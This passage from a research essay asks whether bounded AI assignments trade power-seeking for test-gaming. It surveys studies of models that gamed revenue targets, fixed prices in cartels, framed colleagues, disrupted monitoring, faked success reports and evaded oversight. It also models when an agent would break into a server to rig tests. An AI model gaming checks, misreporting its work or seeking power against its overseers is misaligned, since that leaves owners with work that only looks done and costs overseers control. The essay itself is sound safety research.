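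The same mandate produces different behaviour in different models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. It had largely stopped the deception and power-seeking seen in those models, and it also performed worse on the benchmark. Those tactics returned in Fable 5. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made up competing quotes in negotiations with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. A low rate of power-seeking in one model on bounded work is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the bound unless the same model also does open-ended work.

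#### A fixed target in the same kind of business

*CoffeeBench* (2026) suggests how a business agent may act when it has a definite target. Its agents run coffee companies, and in one experiment two roasters each had a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two companies sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, enough to meet its target, and end up with about as much coffee as before.

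Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and refused. When both roasters ran on GPT-6 Astra, they made this kind of trade in every run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted it in most runs.

The agents gamed the target without needing to dominate a market or get into anyone's systems, which is the trade-off the original claim predicts. But this worked only because a willing partner was available. The experiment doesn't show that the target caused the gaming, since the same sham sale would also help a company told to maximise revenue.

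#### The missing comparison

*CoffeeBench* and Vending-Bench use different businesses and rules, so comparing their results does not isolate the mandate.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) comes closer by adding a mandate to maximise profit to a model's standing instructions. Models with this mandate were more willing to accept an expert's reassurances about safety, rated problems as less severe and were less likely to recommend telling someone higher up. The study shows that a mandate can change behaviour, but it compares a profit mandate with no such mandate, not with a bounded deliverable. It also measures how models treat warnings, not whether they seek resources. No known study varies only whether the assignment is bounded or open-ended.

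Such a study would need both an easy target and a hard one, because testing only the easy one would make bounds look safer than they are. Agents that can honestly earn a target of $1,000 in a month should have little reason to form a cartel. But if they can honestly earn only $800, a cartel may be their best chance of meeting the target, and the bounded agents could behave much like those told to maximise profit.

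### Limits on permissions and budgets

Besides bounding the deliverable, an owner can limit what the agent may use to produce it, such as money, time, accounts and contact with other agents. The owner can set either kind of bound without the other. The shop's revenue agent could have a $50 budget and no passwords, while the checkout agent could have access to every server the company owns. In the Hugging Face incident, the tasks were tightly bounded, but the budgets were large and the limits on access failed.

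OpenAI's later experiments suggest that limits on conduct and access can greatly reduce power-seeking. OpenAI built a test to measure how often models attack systems outside the assignment while working on ExploitGym. The rate with the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product was less than a hundredth of the rate with a simpler research set-up. In another experiment, a second model reviewed actions that needed extra permissions. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every attack transcript that OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary, and the first does not separate the effect of the software from that of the instructions. But neither measure changed the deliverable, which suggests that an owner can reduce power-seeking without making the check easier to game.

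Limits on time and computing have mixed effects. An agent with less time has fewer chances to explore, which fits OpenAI's finding that participation rose with reasoning effort. Near the end of a budget, however, an agent may have little left to lose. Coordinators on the message board looked for agents in this position and recruited them for experiments that could ruin their runs. An owner who sets a short budget should still restrict what the agent can do in its last few minutes.

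Limits on access can also make the work impossible. The agent with the spreadsheet tried to get online because OpenAI had cut it off from the files it needed. The restriction was reasonable, but the agent couldn't do the job under it. Before the shop owner denies her agent access to the live payment system, she should check that it can pass the tests without that access. If she isn't sure, she should let it stop and report what it is missing.

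### Access as a way to rig the tests

The choice model from earlier can include the locked server. A pass is worth 100 to the agent, and rigging the tests is worth 60 if the agent can reach them. Now suppose it has to break into the server first and has a 50% chance of succeeding. The attempt costs 5 in effort and carries a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 100, whether or not it works. Once inside, the agent can rig the tests at the same cost and with the same chance of success as before. The whole plan is worth

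0.5 × (0.95 × 100 − 5) − 5 − 0.3 × 100 = 10

If the agent can build the page honestly, doing so is worth 70, so it has no reason to break in. If two tests contradict each other, honest work is worth −20 and stopping is worth 0. Breaking in is then the best choice, even for an agent that wants access to the server only as a way to pass.

The lock reduces the value of gaming from 60 to 10, but any agent that still games the tests now has to seek power to do it. The lock also makes an honest exit more effective, because the exit now has to be worth only more than 10, rather than more than 60, to compete with gaming. An owner who locks the tests and gives credit for a true report of the contradiction can therefore reduce both gaming and power-seeking.

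A more capable agent is harder for the owner to deter. If it can break in 90% of the time, the same plan is worth 46, and a small credit for stopping is no longer enough. She can offer more credit or watch the server more closely. If closer watching raises the chance of a penalty from 0.3 to 0.8, breaking in is worth −4, and even the more capable agent does better to stop.

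## Whether training on checked tasks produces wider goals

The calculations about the checkout agent have assumed that a pass is worth 100 to it and that it wants nothing after the job ends. Whether that is true depends on what it learned from the many checked tasks in its training, which may have given it a goal that lasts beyond any one job.

### Where an episode ends

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit that developers choose to score, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a model's behaviour in one conversation affects its reward in the next, training may push it to plan across both, even if its developers call each conversation an episode.

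The incentivized episode matters more for safety, and the training schedule limits its length. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing after 1 July can affect the rewards, so the episode lasts six months at most. On a typical coding task, it ends when the tests have run, so whether the code still works months later doesn't affect the reward.

Training can produce a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after the training episode ends, even though it cannot directly reward one. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins during a ten-minute episode. A model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over all time may score the same as one whose goal covers only those ten minutes. Training penalises the longer-term goal only if pursuing it makes the model collect fewer coins during the episode.

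The developer's episode is therefore a separate limit from the owner's bound, and neither one guarantees that the model's own goal is short.

### Why a reward-seeker may want less

Carlsmith compares a model that seeks reward only within the episode with a "schemer", which performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He considers the schemer much more dangerous, mainly because of its longer time horizon. Suppose no AI could seize control from humans for at least six months. A schemer would have reason to start preparing for a takeover at once, but a reward-seeker with shorter episodes would gain nothing by helping, and it would report other AIs that were preparing if reporting earned it more reward.

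An agent with a short horizon also needs fewer resources. Carlsmith expects a reward-seeker, like the bounded agent in the resource model, to have less to gain from destructive power-seeking.

Developers can also find a reward-seeker more easily than a schemer. In what Carlsmith calls an honest test, they truthfully offer a model high reward for behaving badly, for example by giving it control over its own score. A reward-seeker should accept because it pursues only immediate reward, while a schemer may decline because it expects to gain more by staying undetected.

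Reward-seekers and schemers would also do different kinds of bad work. Carlsmith likens a reward-seeker's flawed research to software that impresses a non-technical boss but has bugs, and a schemer's to software written to embezzle money without the boss noticing. Both would pass a weak check. If training on checked tasks produces only reward-seekers, that supports the claim that bounded deliverables trade power-seeking risk for gaming, because such models would game a lot and seek little power.

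This reassurance weakens as episodes get longer. A reward-seeker with month-long episodes has reason to join any attempt to seize its reward system that would increase its reward within the month. Developers can also lengthen the episode by accident. If they sometimes edit old rewards, a model may come to care that nobody ever changes its recorded score. It would then have a reason to hold power indefinitely to protect that record.

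Long episodes may also make beyond-episode goals more likely. Training on month-long tasks puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the following month, but Carlsmith suspects that it builds habits of long-range planning that could serve a longer-term goal, though he admits that part of this is a hazy intuition. He also considers developers who want a model to raise profits over several years but can't wait for the result, and who could instead reward it now for steps that look likely to work. If this succeeds, the model will care about the distant result itself, but its developers may not be able to tell a goal of making profits honestly from one that includes seriously harming other people.

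His alternative resembles a chain of bounded deliverables. Someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year could ask an AI for the next step, reward it for that step alone, and then ask again. The AI would need no goal beyond getting each step approved. This works only if the person can recognise a good step. Otherwise she gets steps that look good but fail. That is gaming again, though it is still safer than having an AI work towards a takeover.

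### How narrow aims could widen

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by the researcher Alex Mallen, argues that reward is only one of several things such a model might want. He calls the whole family fitness-seekers, meaning models that aim to do well in whatever process selects and shapes them. One member cares only about the return on its current action. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at step t is

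r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount rate. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end, and then every action has the same return as the whole episode. A return-seeker would therefore do ordinary work just as a reward-seeker would. But each of its actions serves only itself, which could make a plan that takes hundreds of actions harder to coordinate. Mallen takes little comfort from this, because once some actions had seized the reward system, rewarding all the others would cost almost nothing.

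Another member, the influence-seeker, aims to be the version of the model deployed after release. It will give up reward to avoid being replaced, so its goal is already close to avoiding shutdown.

Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published by Redwood Research, argues that most fitness-seeking models should still be safer than schemers. Humans can easily give a high score, so these models can achieve their goal while people stay in charge. They are also selfish, so one copy would readily report another for a reward. And they tend to reveal themselves early, because the current task is their only chance to achieve their goal.

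A model that seeks reward may not care only about its own. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents shared discoveries that could not improve their own results. A model that has learned to collaborate may care about the rewards other copies get. The change from wanting reward on this task to wanting reward for every copy of the model is also small, since the model still wants reward and only has to count the other copies as itself.

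Mallen's main worry is that a goal could widen after release. A single copy might adopt a long-term goal because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because hiding one problem forced it to hide others. A reward-seeker might also detect that its work is no longer scored and have to settle on another goal. The new goal needs to arise only once if that copy can pass it on through memory files, chat channels or shared code. Long-term goals have an advantage in spreading because they give a copy a reason to recruit others, which seeking a high current score does not. Vaid's experiments showed gaming spreading between agents in roughly this way, but did not test whether long-term goals also spread.

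Reward-seekers could contribute to a loss of control even if their aims stayed narrow:

- They would do careful work only where someone might check it. Safety research is harder to check than work that makes models more capable, so developers could end up with powerful systems and safety plans that merely look sound.
- Anyone who could promise them reward could recruit them, including another AI with larger ambitions.
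- Once they were capable enough, taking control of their rewards by force might be more reliable than trusting people to keep paying.

Attempts to remove reward-seeking could make matters worse. If developers catch a model seizing its own reward, they may train it until it passes their alignment tests. Those tests are also completion checks, and a model can pass them by misbehaving only where developers can't see. Mallen argues that this favours influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to stay hidden. Developers can avoid the problem by not training against their own warning signs, but they may then keep finding that the model is misaligned while they are under pressure to release it.

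Mallen calls much of this speculative. Experiments can test whether a model that learns to game checks also starts to misbehave in other ways, which is an earlier step in the argument.

### Experiments on how gaming spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is the best-known evidence that training on checked tasks produces wider goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that could be gamed. After the models learned to game the tasks, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to be better aligned than they were. Telling the models during training that gaming was acceptable prevented most of this other behavior, although they still gamed the tasks.

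Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute because outsiders had no access to Anthropic's models or tasks. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used programming-contest problems and left three tricks available, such as quitting before the tests could run. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the model had already learned about them from about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts.

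Two of their tests for wider misbehaviour involve power-seeking. In one, the model is a trading assistant whose firm will expand its use of AI if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and the model can invent a violation. In the other, it can try to stop people from introducing a system that would monitor it. These are the results for the models that learned to game after training on the invented documents:

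| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

A rate of 65% is alarming, but the trading test accounts for most of the averages, and two runs of the same model differed on it by 26 percentage points. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained models the same way with the tricks disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to game from the documents alone. They did learn when the prompt also described the tricks, but the larger one came out less misaligned than before.

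*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. The model was trained on 103 coding problems with wrong tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench, until it gamed nearly all of them. Its misalignment rose as it learned to game the tests, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

In a different experiment, gaming barely spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding tasks that could be gamed, without telling the models how. Both learned to game, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. At one point it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. But training made essentially no difference to either model's results on Anthropic's tests for wider misbehaviour. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the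 models during training that gaming was evil, but the models kept gaming without becoming worse in other ways.

These two models could become misaligned, since both did so after training on examples of insecure code. One possible explanation is that they had learned specific tricks rather than a general tendency to misbehave. Models that read thousands of articles about "reward hacking", or a prompt listing its methods, may learn to classify it as one kind of misconduct and themselves as the sort of AI that commits misconduct. A model that discovers the tricks itself may not make that connection. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and length of training, so the explanation remains a guess.

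Training models to game tasks leads to gaming on other tasks more reliably than it leads to other misconduct. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on simple conversations in which an assistant games its task. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, but only some became misaligned in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 8,993 invented tasks. After training on gaming that did little harm, models became more willing to game tasks even when this meant causing serious harm or evading oversight. One scenario scores a drone assistant by the number of hotspots it finds in a storage area that has none. Some models planned to set fire to stored ethanol and then delete the log entry that would have cost them points.

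In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to solve arithmetic puzzles but can also tamper with the program that checks its answers. The model learned to game the checker when only 1% of the examples in its initial training showed gaming, and reinforcement learning then spread the behaviour to other kinds of task.

### Measuring what the model is after

A model that games a test may be following a habit, such as skipping any test that looks difficult, without thinking about who scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces reward-seekers by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

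The experiment used two copies of the same model. One read invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other read documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the "grader gap" is how often the first copy used comprehensions minus how often the second did. Rates of 70% and 30%, for example, would give a gap of 40 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference. The gap would be about zero if the model ignored both preferences, and negative if it followed the users' preference. Both copies read about comprehensions, so that exposure alone can't explain a gap between them.

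Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. So o3 became more responsive to whoever scored it, rather than more obedient in general.

In one test of honesty, o3 has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, which it needs to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise also depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than it had for the early version. In a simpler case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray piece of text indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

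The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. A version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to game had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned gaming less thoroughly.

This is good evidence that o3's training made it more of a reward-seeker, although it comes from a single run. It does not show that o3 acquired a beyond-episode goal, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Carlsmith's relatively safe reward-seeker and his schemer could therefore have the same grader gap.

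### Giving the model its high score

If a model wants something its developers can easily provide, such as a high score, they could use what Mallen calls satiation. They would give the model most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, so that it has little to gain by gaming the check or undermining the developers.

The shop owner's agent shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose it gets 90 whatever happens and a pass adds only 10. The other numbers stay as they were, including the cost of breaking into the server when the tests are locked away:

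| Choice | Value when a pass is worth 100 | Value with 90 guaranteed and 10 for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a possible task | 70 | 79 |
| Honest work on an impossible task | −20 | 70 |
| Rigging tests it can reach | 60 | 64.5 |
| Breaking into the server to rig them | 10 | 57.25 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 90 |

Honest work now scores higher than gaming, even when the task is impossible, and breaking in scores lowest. But doing nothing scores highest, so the agent will do the work only if it also cares about the page. On a task it can complete, it must value the page at 11 or more. Mallen accepts this limit. He expects satiation to improve the work of models that otherwise want to help, but warns that it could make other models less useful. The owner could withhold the reward from an idle agent, but she would then need a check on effort, which the agent could also game.

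Satiation could also strengthen the wrong motive. If a model cares mostly about its score and slightly about long-term power, guaranteeing the score leaves power as the main thing it can still gain. Rivals can also make the model the same offer as the developers. The model has to believe that the developers will keep their promise, and it may not if it discovers that they have lied to it about rewards before. Even Mallen does not expect satiation to work indefinitely as models become more capable.

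### Giving gaming a harmless meaning

Another approach is to assume that a model will game some checks in training and to try to make it do so from a motive that is harmless in other settings. The usual method is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic used in its experiment. The training prompt describes gaming as permitted or even wanted. The model can then game the task while still following instructions, so it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of AI that defies its developers.

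Jose and Stastny got the same result as Anthropic. In one prompt, they told Llama that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to game, but it ended up about as well aligned as models that had never gamed. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit in their models. Anthropic also reports that developers may find it hard to predict which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

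Jose and Stastny tried to teach a model that gaming is harmless before training started, so that developers would not need a special prompt for every task. They used about 56,000 invented documents in which gaming helps developers find and repair faults. The documents seemed to work, since the model described gaming favorably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own gamed answers. After it learned to game, however, it became more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of gaming is therefore a poor guide to how learning to game will affect it.

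Inoculation can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code written in response to requests that gave an educational purpose. The model behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned that the task was educational. In other experiments, a prompt resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger bad behaviour even if it had the opposite meaning.

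Mixing good examples in with the bad ones left a similar weakness. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format. This trigger is a particular problem for a coding agent, because most of its prompts are of this kind. The shop owner could have a pleasant conversation with the model and still learn little about what it will do on her server.

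Most of these models learned from fixed examples, but companies use inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, but some remained. Mallen suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the inoculation prompt, on tasks with the best checks available, so that developers don't rely entirely on the model behaving well once the prompt's permission is removed.

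### Do the two risks rise together?

If gaming makes a model more likely to frame a colleague or disable its monitoring, the downside in the third proposition includes some of the risk that the bound was meant to remove. The experiments show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Training on gameable checks reliably teaches gaming and, in o3's case, attention to the grader. It leads to power-seeking in only some models, and none of these experiments has shown it producing a lasting goal that extends beyond the episode.

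Even where the risks rise together, the owner may be better off with a bounded assignment. Suppose a model would seek power in 5 of every 100 open-ended jobs and 1 of every 100 bounded ones, and that training on gameable checks triples both rates. The bounded job is still safer, at 3 in 100 compared with 15, but it is more dangerous than it would be with a model trained on better checks.

The problem in these experiments was that the checks could be gamed, not that the tasks had an end. When Jose and Stastny fixed the weaknesses in their tests, training on the same problems did not produce the rise in misalignment. In the low-harm study, a version of GPT-4.1 trained only on tasks that could not be gamed later gamed less than before. Developers who fix the checks used in training can therefore reduce both gaming and any power-seeking that results from it, rather than trading one for the other.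 Training on an open-ended score with a loophole might lead to the same bad behavior as training on a gameable pass mark, but no one has yet trained matching models on both to find out.

For a model that has already become a reward-seeker, Mallen recommends something close to a bounded deliverable. He would ask many separate agents to each improve one part of a training process on a small budget, instead of asking one agent to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities", because taking over is a poor way to score well on a small job. He expects this division to make the agents worse at working towards a shared goal. The approach also depends on each agent believing that its episode ends with its own small job, and it offers much less protection against a model that already cares about what happens after the episode.
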